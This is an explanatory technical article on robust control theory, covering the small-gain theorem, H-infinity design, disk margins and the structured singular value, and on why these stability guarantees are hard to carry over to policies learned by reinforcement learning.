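# Robust control and learned policies: why the guarantees do not transfer, and how reinforcement learning defines robustness

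## Feedback loops, learned policies and where disturbances enter

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs feedback controllers to keep working when the real machine differs from the mathematical model used in the design. It took shape from the late 1970s. The designer typically specifies a set of systems around the model, called an uncertainty set, and proves that the controller keeps every one of them stable. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. The resulting controller usually has no design model, uncertainty set or proof. Reinforcement learning researchers also write about robustness, but they mean several things by it.

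### One loop, described twice

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines a dynamical system as one whose behaviour changes over time, often in response to outside forcing. Feedback connects two such systems so that each influences the other. In a car's cruise control, for example, the controller measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle. This changes the speed, which the controller then measures again, so the controller and the car form a closed loop. Control engineers call the car the plant, and anything from outside that pushes it away from the desired behaviour a disturbance. The main disturbance in cruise control is the slope of the road (Murray and Åström, *Cruise control*, 2019).

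Feedback makes a machine less sensitive to hills and to variations in its own parts. It can also make matters worse, since a loop can oscillate or run away where the plant alone would have done neither. A toy version of the car shows how. Let $e_t$ be the speed error after $t$ seconds, in metres per second above the set speed, and let the controller act once a second with a force of $-k e_t$ newtons, braking when the car is too fast and accelerating when it is too slow. On a flat road, ignoring air drag, a car of mass $m$ kilograms then follows

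$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right) e_t .$$

With a mass of 1,000 kg and $k = 500$, the error halves every second. With $k = 2{,}500$, the controller corrects harder and the loop is unstable. The factor in brackets is −1.5, so a car going 2 m/s too fast is 3 m/s too slow a second later, then 4.5 m/s too fast, and the error keeps growing.

Stability, in plain words, means that a small push has only small consequences, for ever. Write $x_t$ for the state of the loop at time $t$ (here just the speed error) and $x^*$ for the point where it should rest. The loop is stable at $x^*$ if

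$$\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is a } \delta > 0 \text{ such that } \|x_0 - x^*\| < \delta \ \Rightarrow\ \|x_t - x^*\| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0 .$$

For any bound $\varepsilon$, however tight, there is a range of starting points $\delta$ from which the loop stays within that bound. Engineers normally also want the state to return to $x^*$, and they call both properties together asymptotic stability. The toy car is asymptotically stable exactly when $k$ is between 0 and $2m$.

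Reinforcement learning describes the same loop as a Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set out the formalism in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where a footnote supplies the dictionary: agent, environment and action stand for what engineers call controller, plant and control signal. The process has five ingredients:

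- a set of states $s$ (for the car, its speed and perhaps the gradient);
- a set of actions $a$ (throttle and brake settings);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $r$, one number per step (say, minus the squared speed error);
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The formalism assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. Sensors often provide less than this. The problem is then partially observable,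 and the policy has to work from a history of readings or an estimate of the state.

The toy car moves deterministically, but transitions can be random. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. If it searches with a well-charged battery, the charge stays high with probability $\alpha$ and drops to low with probability $1 - \alpha$. The reward is $1$ for each can and $-3$ if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. A control engineer would write such a plant as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$, where $u_t$ is the control signal and $w_t$ is a random disturbance. The function $f$ and the distribution of $w_t$ together determine $P$, so the two descriptions carry the same information. Control engineers first check whether $x_t$ stays near $x^*$, whereas the goal in reinforcement learning is a high expected return, which has no term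 for stability unless someone builds one into the reward.

### How training produces a policy

The policy is now usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters. To train it, an algorithm runs the policy in the environment, records states, actions and rewards, adjusts the parameters in a direction that should raise the return, and repeats. Value-based methods such as deep Q-networks estimate the return of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjust the policy's parameters directly. Actor-critic methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) train a value estimate and a policy together.

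Reinforcement learning algorithms all need a great deal of trial and error, which is slow and costly on a physical robot and wears out the robot, so training mostly happens in a simulator. In their survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022) point out that even advanced simulators deviate from the real system, and that performance drops significantly when a policy moves from the simulator to the real system. Researchers call this the sim-to-real gap. Slight deviations in mass or friction, they write, can decide between success and failure. They add that training on the real hardware does not remove the problem, because policies trained that way also do badly under disturbances that never came up in training.

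### Measuring sensitivity and difference

To say how sensitive a policy is, both fields use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$L = \sup_{s \ne s'} \frac{\|\pi(s) - \pi(s')\|}{\|s - s'\|} .$$

For the cruise controller with $k = 500$, $L$ is 500 newtons per metre per second, so speed readings of 30.0 and 30.2 m/s produce commands 100 newtons apart. A neural network can be flat in one region and steep in another, and $L$ is its steepest slope. If a network accelerates with 1,000 newtons at 30.0 m/s and brakes with 1,000 newtons at 30.1 m/s, its constant is at least 20,000, even if its output changes slowly everywhere else.

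Comparing transition probabilities, or policies that choose actions at random, requires a distance between probability distributions. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery stays high with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.7 in the office. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, here 0.2. It is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It is not a distance in the strict sense because its value depends on the order of the distributions. Here it is about 0.116 with the simulator first and 0.154 with the office first.

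### Four places where the loop can differ from training

Moos and colleagues sort the literature by which part of the decision process is allowed to vary. Their four categories are uncertain transition probabilities (discussed together with uncertain rewards), outside forces on the plant, corrupted actions and corrupted observations. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks built on a similar scheme, with a module that can alter the loop at each point. The policy receives an altered state $\tilde{s}$ in place of $s$, the plant receives an altered action $\tilde{a}$ in place of $a$, and the transition probabilities may differ from the nominal ones. The sizes in the table come from that benchmark.

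| Where the difference enters | What changes | Category in Moos and colleagues | Example of a size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | $P$ | transition, or outside disturbance | a simulated robot's torso length goes from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Action as carried out | $a$ becomes $\tilde{a}$ | action | random noise on each command, standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 |
| Observation | $s$ becomes $\tilde{s}$ | observation | random noise on the observed state, standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 |
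| Reward | $r$ becomes $\tilde{r}$ | discussed with transition | random noise on a safety score, standard deviation 0.15 or 0.3 |

In the toy car, a change in the dynamics can do much more harm than a hill. Suppose an engineer tunes the controller at $k = 2{,}500$ while the car tows a trailer, for a total mass of 2,000 kg. The factor in the loop is then −0.25, and errors die out quickly. Without the trailer, the car's mass is 1,000 kg, the factor is −1.5, and the loop is unstable. On a 2% gradient, gravity pulls the 1,000 kg car back with about 196 newtons, and with $k = 500$ the car settles roughly 0.4 m/s below the set speed. The distinction is not sharp, because a force that varies with the car's motion can have the same effect as a change of mass. Moos and colleagues therefore treat outside forces as another way of expressing uncertain dynamics.

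An error in the action is hard to distinguish from an error in the dynamics. If the engine delivers 20% more force than the controller commands, the toy loop behaves exactly as if the car were a sixth lighter, because only the ratio $k/m$ matters. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that train against deliberate interference, classifies every perturbed action as an alteration of the transition function. Sutton and Barto also place a robot's motors in the environment rather than in the agent, so a worn motor is a changed environment. Treating action errors as a separate category is still useful because it is easy to add noise to a command in any simulator, while changing the physics requires modifying the simulator itself.

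A false reading doesn't change the plant's true state. As Schott and colleagues note, it affects the future only if it changes the action; a change in the dynamics at a single step alters everything after it. If the car's speedometer reads 1 m/s too high, the car settles 1 m/s too slow. No constant bias, however large, can make a stable toy loop unstable, but a delay can. With $k = 1{,}500$ and a mass of 1,000 kg, the loop is stable without delay, but if each reading arrives one second late, the error follows $e_{t+1} = e_t - 1.5\,e_{t-1}$ and its swings grow by about 22% a second.

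The surveys seem to disagree about whether to include the reward among the places where disturbances enter. Schott and colleagues leave it out because only training uses the reward function. Gu and colleagues include it because, in their setting, the learner updates its policy from the corrupted reward. Each survey is right about its own setting, since a wrong reward during training yields a different policy but has no effect afterwards unless the policy is still learning.

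So the controller tuned with the trailer is robust to any constant speedometer bias but not to losing the trailer. Calling it "robust" conveys almost nothing without stating the disturbance and its maximum size. There is also no way to convert between the sizes of different disturbances, such as sensor noise of 0.15 and a longer torso. Even for one kind of disturbance, size alone may not determine how much performance falls. Gu and colleagues trained PPO on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and disturbed its observations with noise between 0.2 and 0.8, either drawn at random or chosen by a large language model acting as an adversary. The adversary's noise, confined to the same range, reduced the policy's reward noticeably more than random noise did, and attacks every 100 steps reduced it more than attacks every 500. In their tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, performance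 fell quickly as random noise on states or actions grew, and fell furthest when the noise appeared only after training.

The benchmark has a little evidence on whether robustness at one place carries over to another. Gu and colleagues tested ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that corrupts its observations, on two robot-arm tasks where the surroundings changed instead. For example, a door's distance and handle height varied together. ATLA did worse than RSC, which is designed for such correlated changes. Two tasks are thin support for a general claim, and two people who worked on the benchmark had also helped develop RSC, but the result is what we would expect from the toy car example.

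## How robust control turns a model and an uncertainty set into a guarantee

For the toy car, the inequality $0 < k < 2m$ determines which masses are safe. Real plants rarely have such a simple condition, because they have many states and the uncertainty may involve more than a few constants. A motor may respond late, for example, or a wing may bend in ways the model leaves out. Robust control handles these cases with one procedure. The engineer writes down a nominal model and a set of possible deviations from it, then rearranges the loop into two blocks, one containing everything known and the other everything unknown. If the gains of the two blocks multiply to less than one, the loop is stable for every deviation in the set.

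### The procedure on a small plant

Take the plant

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + (1 + d)\,u_t .$$

It could be a crude model of a balancing robot, with $x_t$ the tilt in degrees and $u_t$ the correction from the motors. Without correction, the tilt grows by 20% each step. The unknown is $d$. At $d = -0.3$, for instance, the motors deliver 30% less than the policy commands. The policy is $u_t = -k x_t$ with $k = 1$.

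In the nominal model, $d = 0$ and the closed loop is $x_{t+1} = 0.2\,x_t$, so each step removes four fifths of any tilt.

The uncertainty set contains every $d$ up to some size, and the engineer wants to know how large that size can be. One number is enough to describe this set, but a model's error often depends on frequency, meaning how fast the signals change. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) plots the measured responses of many hard disk drives against a simple model meant for controller design. The model fits well at low frequencies, but at higher ones the drives' responses scatter around it in both strength and timing. An engineer would therefore allow small deviations at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies.

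To separate the loop, write $w_t = d\,u_t$ for the part of the push that the model does not predict. The known part is then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.2\,x_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -x_t ,$$

which takes in $w$ and puts out $u$. The unknown part takes in $u$ and puts out $w = d\,u$. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, do the same for a weight on a spring with a damper, where mass, stiffness and damping are all uncertain. They write each as its nominal value times one plus a scaled unknown, collect the three unknowns in a diagonal matrix $\Delta$, and put everything else in a fixed matrix $M$. If several such components are wired together, the result is again one $M$ and one $\Delta$, so the method extends to large systems.

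We now bound the two gains, measuring the size of a signal by $\|w\| = \sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}$. The unknown part multiplies its input by $d$, so its gain is $|d|$. For the known part, starting from rest, the equation $x_{t+1} = 0.2\,x_t + w_t$ gives $\|x\| \le 0.2\,\|x\| + \|w\|$, so $\|u\| = \|x\| \le 1.25\,\|w\|$. The known part's gain is exactly 1.25, because a steady push of $w_t = 1$ makes the tilt settle at 1.25, and the ratio $\|u\|/\|w\|$ approaches 1.25 as the push lasts longer.

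The product of the gains is $1.25\,|d|$, which is below one whenever $|d| < 0.8$. The loop is stable for all such $d$.

### The small-gain theorem

The last step uses a theorem that Zames (1966) proved in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*. By this theorem, the closed loop is bounded if the gain around the open loop is less than one. The proof does not assume that the systems are linear or that their behaviour stays the same over time.

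The proof is short. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, give the definition it needs. A system has gain at most $\gamma$ if, for every input and every time $T$, the output up to $T$ is at most $\gamma$ times as large as the input up to $T$. Let the known part $M$ have gain $\gamma_M$ and the unknown part $\Delta$ have gain $\gamma_\Delta$, and let an outside push $v$ enter alongside $w$, so that $u = M(w + v)$ and $w = \Delta(u)$. Writing $\|\cdot\|_T$ for the size up to time $T$,

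$$\|u\|_T \;\le\; \gamma_M\big(\|w\|_T + \|v\|_T\big) \;\le\; \gamma_M\gamma_\Delta\,\|u\|_T + \gamma_M\,\|v\|_T .$$

If $\gamma_M\gamma_\Delta < 1$, moving the first term to the left gives

$$\|u\|_T \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_M}{1 - \gamma_M\gamma_\Delta}\,\|v\|_T .$$

This holds for every $T$, so a finite external input can produce only a finite response. The cut-off at $T$ ensures that $\|u\|_T$ is finite before we subtract it. In physical terms, a signal shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and its successive returns add up to a finite total.

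For the robot with $|d| \le 0.6$, the product is 0.75 and the response is at most five times the push. This bound is tight, because at $d = -0.6$ the loop is $x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + v_t$, and a steady push of 1 holds the tilt at 5. For a linear loop with no hidden unstable part, boundedness in this sense also implies asymptotic stability.

With constant $d$, the closed loop is $x_{t+1} = (0.2 - d)\,x_t$, which is stable exactly when $-0.8 < d < 1.2$. The theorem's bound of 0.8 matches the lower limit but excludes the stable values between 0.8 and 1.2. This is because gain measures size without sign, so any uncertainty set defined by a gain bound must include $d = -0.9$, which makes the loop unstable, if it includes $d = 0.9$.

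The theorem also covers much more than constants. Suppose the unpredicted part of the push arrives one step late, $w_t = d\,u_{t-1}$. The loop is then stable only up to $d = 1$, and longer delays bring the limit down towards 0.8. The loop stays stable with any unknown part whose gain is below 0.8, even if that part is delayed, nonlinear or varies over time. Khong and van der Schaft proved a converse for certain linear systems that vary over time. If the loop has to be stable with every unknown part up to a given gain, the known part must satisfy the small-gain condition. The test is therefore too cautious when the set contains deviations that cannot occur in the actual machine, and the fault lies in the set rather than the test.

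### The H-infinity norm and worst-case design

When a linear system does not change over time, a sine wave going in produces a sine wave of the same frequency coming out, with a different amplitude and a shift in time. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies:

$$\|G\|_\infty = \max_{\omega}\; \bar\sigma\big(G(e^{i\omega})\big) .$$

Here $G(e^{i\omega})$ is the system's response at frequency $\omega$, which is a complex number if there is one input and one output and a matrix if there are several. $\bar\sigma$ is the largest singular value, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a stable system, this norm equals the gain in the small-gain theorem. The known part of the robot has $G(z) = -1/(z - 0.2)$. It amplifies very slow inputs by a factor of 1.25 and shrinks inputs that change sign at every step to 0.83 of their size, so its norm is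 1.25.

George Zames, J. William Helton and Allen Tannenbaum introduced H-infinity methods around 1980, when control engineers had become uneasy about the controllers then in fashion. John Doyle had shown in 1978 that a controller with the best possible average cost can have almost no stability margin. In H-infinity design the engineer chooses the controller that makes the norm of the closed loop as small as possible. This amounts to a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the disturbance $w$:

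$$\min_{K}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_t \big(|z_t|^2 - \gamma^2 |w_t|^2\big) .$$

The signal $z$ is what the engineer wants to keep small, such as tracking errors, and the sum is reduced by $\gamma^2$ for each unit of disturbance energy the opponent uses. If some controller $K$ keeps the sum at or below zero for every $w$, the gain from $w$ to $z$ is at most $\gamma$. The engineer then lowers $\gamma$ until no controller succeeds. Software does this by solving a pair of matrix equations, called Riccati equations, or an equivalent convex optimisation problem. The objective contains no probabilities, so even disturbances that would almost never happen count in full.

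In the robot's case the signal to keep small is $u$, because it drives the unknown part. The gain from $w$ to $u$ is $k/(k - 0.2)$ for $k$ between 0.2 and 1.2, and $k/(2.2 - k)$ for $k$ between 1.2 and 2.2. It is smallest at $k = 1.2$, where it equals 1.2, so the best design tolerates $|d|$ up to 0.83, compared with 0.8 for $k = 1$. No linear controller, however complicated, does better, because this gain cannot fall below the plant's growth factor of 1.2. If the tilt doubled at every step, the best controller would tolerate $|d|$ only up to 0.5.

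### Gain, phase and disk margins

Engineers often state robustness as a stability margin. Seiler and colleagues define the usual margins by inserting a factor $f$ into the loop, where $f = 1$ gives the nominal plant.

- The gain margin is the range of positive real $f$ for which the loop stays stable.
- The phase margin is the largest angle $\phi$ such that the loop stays stable for every shift $f = e^{-i\theta}$ with $|\theta| < \phi$. A time delay produces such a shift.
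- The disk margin is the size of the largest disk of complex $f$ for which the loop stays stable, which allows changes of gain and phase together.

The robot with $k = 1$ has a gain margin from 0.2 to 2.2, which is the exact interval for $d$ shifted by one. Its phase margin is about 53 degrees, which at the critical frequency equals a delay of exactly one time step. If every command arrives one step late, the loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - x_{t-1}$, and its oscillation neither grows nor dies out.

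Let $L$ be the response once round the open loop and $S = 1/(1+L)$. Seiler and colleagues prove that the disk margin is

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{1}{\left\| S + \tfrac{\sigma - 1}{2} \right\|_\infty} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a number the engineer picks to set whether the disk leans towards increases or decreases in gain. With $\sigma = -1$ the disk is $f = 1 + \delta$ with $|\delta| < \alpha_{\max}$, and for the robot the formula returns the 0.8 of the small-gain calculation. With $\sigma = 1$ the disk is $f = 1/(1 - \delta)$. The margin is then 0.545, and it guarantees stability for gains from 0.65 to 2.2. This second disk recovers the upper end of the exact interval that the first one missed. Much of the apparent caution in the first result came from the shape of the set.

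Large gain and phase margins do not imply a large disk margin. Seiler and colleagues give an example of a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin from 0.2 to 2.1. Both are comfortable by the usual rules of thumb, but a small simultaneous change in gain and phase makes the loop unstable. They note that this was seldom a problem when engineers shaped controllers by hand, because those controllers were too simple to produce such loops. An optimiser searching over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to simultaneous changes.

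### Using knowledge of where the uncertainty sits

Joint changes matter more when a plant has several inputs. In a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two inputs, Seiler and colleagues vary the gain of one input while holding the other fixed. The loop remains stable for any positive gain and has a phase margin of 90 degrees. Despite these large margins, multiplying one input by 0.9 and the other by 1.1 makes the loop unstable. When both gains may vary independently, stability is guaranteed only if each stays between 0.905 and 1.105.

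Testing one input at a time is therefore too optimistic. Applying the small-gain theorem to the whole system at once can be far too pessimistic. Suppose that at some frequency the known part of a machine with two motors is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

An unpredicted push from the second motor has a tenfold effect on the first motor's command, but a push from the first has no effect on the second's command. The largest singular value of $M$ is about 10, so the small-gain theorem allows deviations only up to 0.1. The limit is this low because the theorem also covers errors in which the first motor's command affects the second motor's push, which then feeds back into the first motor's command with a gain of 10. If each motor's error depends only on its own command, this loop can't exist, and $M$ tolerates deviations up to 2.

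The structured singular value, written $\mu$, takes account of this knowledge. Packard and Doyle define it as

$$\mu_{\boldsymbol\Delta}(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \in \boldsymbol\Delta,\ \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}} ,$$

with $\mu = 0$ if no such $\Delta$ exists. The set $\boldsymbol\Delta$ contains only matrices with the right pattern, here diagonal ones. When the determinant is zero, a signal can circulate in the loop with nothing driving it, so $1/\mu$ is the size of the smallest deviation of the permitted kind that breaks the loop. In the example $\mu = 0.5$. For a dynamic system the engineer takes the peak of $\mu$ over all frequencies, and the loop is stable for every permitted deviation smaller than one over that peak.

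The extra precision is hard to compute. Braatz, Young and colleagues, in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994), proved that computing $\mu$ is NP-hard when some of the unknowns are real numbers, such as masses. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most experts believe that none exists. Toker and Özbay, in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998), extended the result to purely complex unknowns, which stand for neglected dynamics. When all the unknowns are real, even approximating $\mu$ is hard. Fu, in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* (1997), proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within any given factor of $\mu$, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

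These results concern worst cases, and in practice engineers compute bounds on $\mu$. They get an upper bound by changing the units of each channel, which changes the largest singular value but not $\mu$. In the two-motor example, suitable units shrink the 10 to almost nothing and lower the bound to 0.5. Finding the best units is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably. According to *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020), the bound is exact for up to three separate complex blocks of uncertainty, or five if $M$ is real. For larger complex problems, Fu notes, it overshoots by at most a factor proportional to the size of the matrix. Actual gaps can be much smaller. In an application reported in *Exact Solution for the Rank-One Structured Singular Value* (2023), the upper bounds were within 5% of the exact values, and the time to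 compute them grew roughly as the 2.8th power of the number of states.

Only the upper bound on $\mu$ can prove that a loop is safe. A lower bound comes from finding a deviation that destabilizes the loop, and failing to find a smaller one does not show that none exists. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) builds on this kind of search to estimate $\mu$ from data, so its estimate can show that a loop is fragile but not that it is safe.

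### Where the theory struggles

An engineer who is unsure how wrong the model is will choose a large uncertainty set, but if the set is too large, there may be no acceptable controller. If the robot's $d$ might be 0.9 in either direction, no linear controller passes the small-gain test. A smaller set makes a guarantee possible again, but the guarantee does not apply if the real motors lie outside the set. Structure helps when the engineer knows where the errors enter, and other theorems help when the engineer knows something besides the size of the errors. For example, a passive system never gives out more energy than it has received. Khong and van der Schaft discuss a robot that touches an unknown passive object. Stability follows if the robot satisfies a suitable energy condition, even though the object's gain may be large. *The Singular Angle of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) gives a stability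 test based on an angle instead of a gain, and *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) continues work on combining the two kinds of condition.

Zames's theorem applies to nonlinear plants, but their gain is harder to find because the frequency-by-frequency calculation works only for linear systems. Engineers therefore usually replace the plant with a linear approximation around one operating point. Seiler and colleagues do this for a model of an aircraft's pitch and vertical motion. The disk margin is 0.774 for errors at the control input alone and 0.428 when the aerodynamic force and moment may also be wrong. Both margins are for the linear approximation, and a violent manoeuvre could take the aircraft far from the operating point where that approximation holds. Integral quadratic constraints are a more general way to describe what an unknown or nonlinear block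 can do to a signal. They reduce this problem, and researchers have since applied them to neural network policies.

Saturation, the limit on what a motor can deliver, affects nearly every machine. Suppose the balancing robot's motors are exact except that they cannot push harder than 1. If the policy commands 2, the plant receives 1, just as if $d$ were $-0.5$. At a command of 5, the equivalent $d$ is $-0.8$, the edge of the guaranteed range. The robot recovers from any tilt below 5 degrees. Above 5 degrees, the plant adds more than 1 degree of tilt at each step, which is more than the motors can remove, so no policy can bring the robot back. The linear analysis with $d = 0$ leaves out this limit, and in it the loop loses four fifths of its error per step from any starting point. The engineer therefore has to add the limit to the analysis and accept a guarantee that holds only for a limited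 range of tilts.

### What the proof needed

The proof that the robot is stable for every $|d| < 0.8$ relied on four things:

1. A model simple enough to analyse. The growth factor of 1.2 and the way $u$ enters the equation determined the known part of the loop.
2. An uncertainty set with a definite size. A motor that delivers a tenth of its command has $d = -0.9$ and lies outside the set, so the proof does not cover it.
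3. A controller with a known bound on its gain. For $u = -kx$ the bound is $k$ at every tilt, and because the policy is also linear, combining it with the plant gave the exact figure of 1.25.
4. Stability as the property to prove. The small-gain theorem bounds how strongly the loop responds to a push, and it has no term for reward.

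## Which steps of that guarantee fail when the policy is learned

Suppose a reinforcement learning algorithm had found the balancing robot's policy after a few million steps in a simulator. If that policy were $u = -x$, the robot would tolerate the same motor errors as before, $|d| < 0.8$, because the small-gain theorem does not depend on how the controller was found. With a learned policy, though, the engineer usually lacks the means to prove such a tolerance. Better software could supply some of the missing parts of the proof, but others require an assumption about the plant that training cannot replace.

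### A simulator gives samples, not a gain

We could compute the known part of the robot's gain of 1.25 because the equation $x_{t+1} = 0.2\,x_t + w_t$ holds for every possible push. A simulator for a walking robot is a program that returns the next state for a given state and action. An engineer can try a million pushes in it and record the largest amplification, but an untried push may be amplified more. Sampling therefore gives a lower bound on the gain, but the small-gain theorem needs an upper bound.

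A finite number of tests is enough only if the engineer assumes something about how the plant behaves between the tested points, usually that its behaviour changes no faster than some known rate. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) calls such smoothness assumptions strong and notes that methods which confine a learner to a safe region of states typically depend on them. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Testing every combination of ten values per variable takes ten tests for one variable and a trillion for twelve.

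Contact with the ground makes the assumption doubtful. If a foot lands on the edge of a stair in one run and a millimetre short of it in the next, the outcomes differ by the height of the stair, so the ratio of the changes is enormous. An engineer can still recover a model away from such events. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, note that an engineer can linearise a nonlinear plant around its resting point and treat the rest as a separate nonlinear part. The proof then needs a bound on that nonlinear part, which is again hard to get from samples.

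With a camera, the control loop also includes the mapping from the robot's state to pixels, which depends on the lighting and the background. *Learning The Linear Quadratic Regulator From Nonlinear Observations* covers a case where a theoretical guarantee is still possible. It assumes that the hidden state follows linear dynamics and that the learner's class of functions, such as neural networks, contains a decoder that can recover this state from the observations. The amount of data needed to find a near-optimal policy then depends on the number of hidden state variables and the capacity of the class, not on the number of pixels.

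### Estimating the uncertainty set from data

Training doesn't produce an uncertainty set either. A policy trained at $d = 0$ comes with no statement about whether the real motors may be 10% weak or respond late. The classical engineer also has to choose a set, but must write it down to carry out the proof. Donti and colleagues write that robust control gives guarantees where the uncertainty can be bounded in specific ways, whereas deep reinforcement learning is not restricted to such problems.

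Dean and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed getting the set from data. The linear quadratic regulator is the problem of controlling a linear plant at the lowest total cost, where the cost of each step is a quadratic function of the state and the action. Their method fits a linear model to a few experimental trials, uses random matrix theory to bound the distance between the model and the true plant, and designs a controller using both the model and the bound.

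On the balancing robot, a short small-gain calculation shows which controllers are stable for every plant within such a bound. Suppose the true plant is $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$, and the data give estimates of 1.2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, each wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. With $u = -kx$, the part of the next tilt that the model fails to predict is at most $(1 + k)\,\varepsilon\,|x|$, so the loop is stable if

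$$(1 + k)\,\varepsilon < 1 - |1.2 - k| .$$

The controller with $k = 1$ tolerates estimation errors of up to 0.4. Lowering $k$ to 0.376 works the motors less, but the controller then tolerates errors of only up to 0.13. Since statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, certifying the controller with the lower $k$ takes about ten times as much data.

When data are scarce, ignoring the error in the estimates can make the robot fall. Suppose an engineer treats the estimates as exact and chooses $k = 0.376$. If the true growth factor is 1.4 instead of 1.2, the tilt grows by about 2% a step and the robot falls, whereas $k = 1$ would have kept it upright. But Mania, Tu and Recht showed in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that when the error is small enough, the extra control cost from ignoring it falls with the square of the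 error, while the bound of Dean and colleagues falls only in proportion to the error. So the robust design matters most early on, when a controller that ignores the error might not stabilise the plant.

This method has been hard to extend beyond linear plants with a fully visible state. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (Zheng, Furieri and colleagues, 2020) extends it to sensors that measure only part of the state, but the proof covers only plants that are stable without control, which rules out the balancing robot.

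Nonlinear plants are harder because data determine less about them. A linear plant with 12 states and 4 inputs has 192 unknown coefficients, which are the same in every state, so a trial at any tilt or speed provides information about the plant's behavior everywhere. A nonlinear plant may behave one way in every state that anyone has tested and another way elsewhere. In the method of Dean and colleagues, the data therefore fix the size of the uncertainty set, but its shape comes from the assumption of linearity. A larger data set cannot remove this part of the failure.

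### How loose a bound on a network's gain can be

For the linear policy $u = -kx$ the gain is $k$. For a neural network someone has to compute it, and finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The usual substitute is to multiply the largest stretch of each layer,

$$L \;\le\; \prod_{\ell} \bar\sigma(W_\ell) ,$$

where $W_\ell$ is the matrix of weights in layer $\ell$. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this arguably the most popular bound for large networks because it is easy to compute, but they warn that it can be far too high.

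A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Take a plant that settles by itself, $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$, such as a damped pendulum hanging down. Its gain from $u$ to $x$ is 2, so a loop passes the small-gain test if the policy's gain is below 0.5. Let the policy be

$$u = -0.4\,\max(x, 0) + 0.4\,\max(-x, 0) ,$$

which is simply $u = -0.4x$ written as a network. The true gain is 0.4, the product round the loop is 0.8, and the loop passes comfortably. In fact the tilt shrinks to a tenth at every step. The two layers have norms of 1.41 and 0.57, which multiply to 0.8. With this bound the product round the loop is 1.6, and the same loop fails.

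The bound is twice the true gain because it allows for both hidden units responding at once, although one responds only to positive tilts and the other only to negative ones. Depth widens the gap. Suppose we insert a layer in which each unit subtracts the other unit's previous value from its own and sets negative results to zero. The policy is still exactly $-0.4x$, but the new layer has a norm of 2 and doubles the bound. With two such layers, the bound is 3.2, eight times the true gain.

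An engineer can also limit the gain during training. Jin and Lavaei rescale the layers whenever the network's Lipschitz constant exceeds the limit that their stability proof allows. Enforcing such a limit through the product of norms weakens the policy when that bound is loose. The small network above would pass the test only if it corrected less than a quarter of the tilt per step, and the version with two extra layers only if it corrected less than a sixteenth.

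LipSDP, a tighter method based on convex optimisation, uses the fact that each unit's slope lies between 0 and 1, and it often gives a much lower bound than the product of norms. On the small network it would still return 0.8, because it allows both units to have slope 1 at the same time. Exact methods keep track of which units can be active together, but according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) they work only for small networks. Syed and Hu call scaling LipSDP to very large networks an open question. These are mostly limits of present tools, although NP-hardness suggests that no fast method will be exact for every network.

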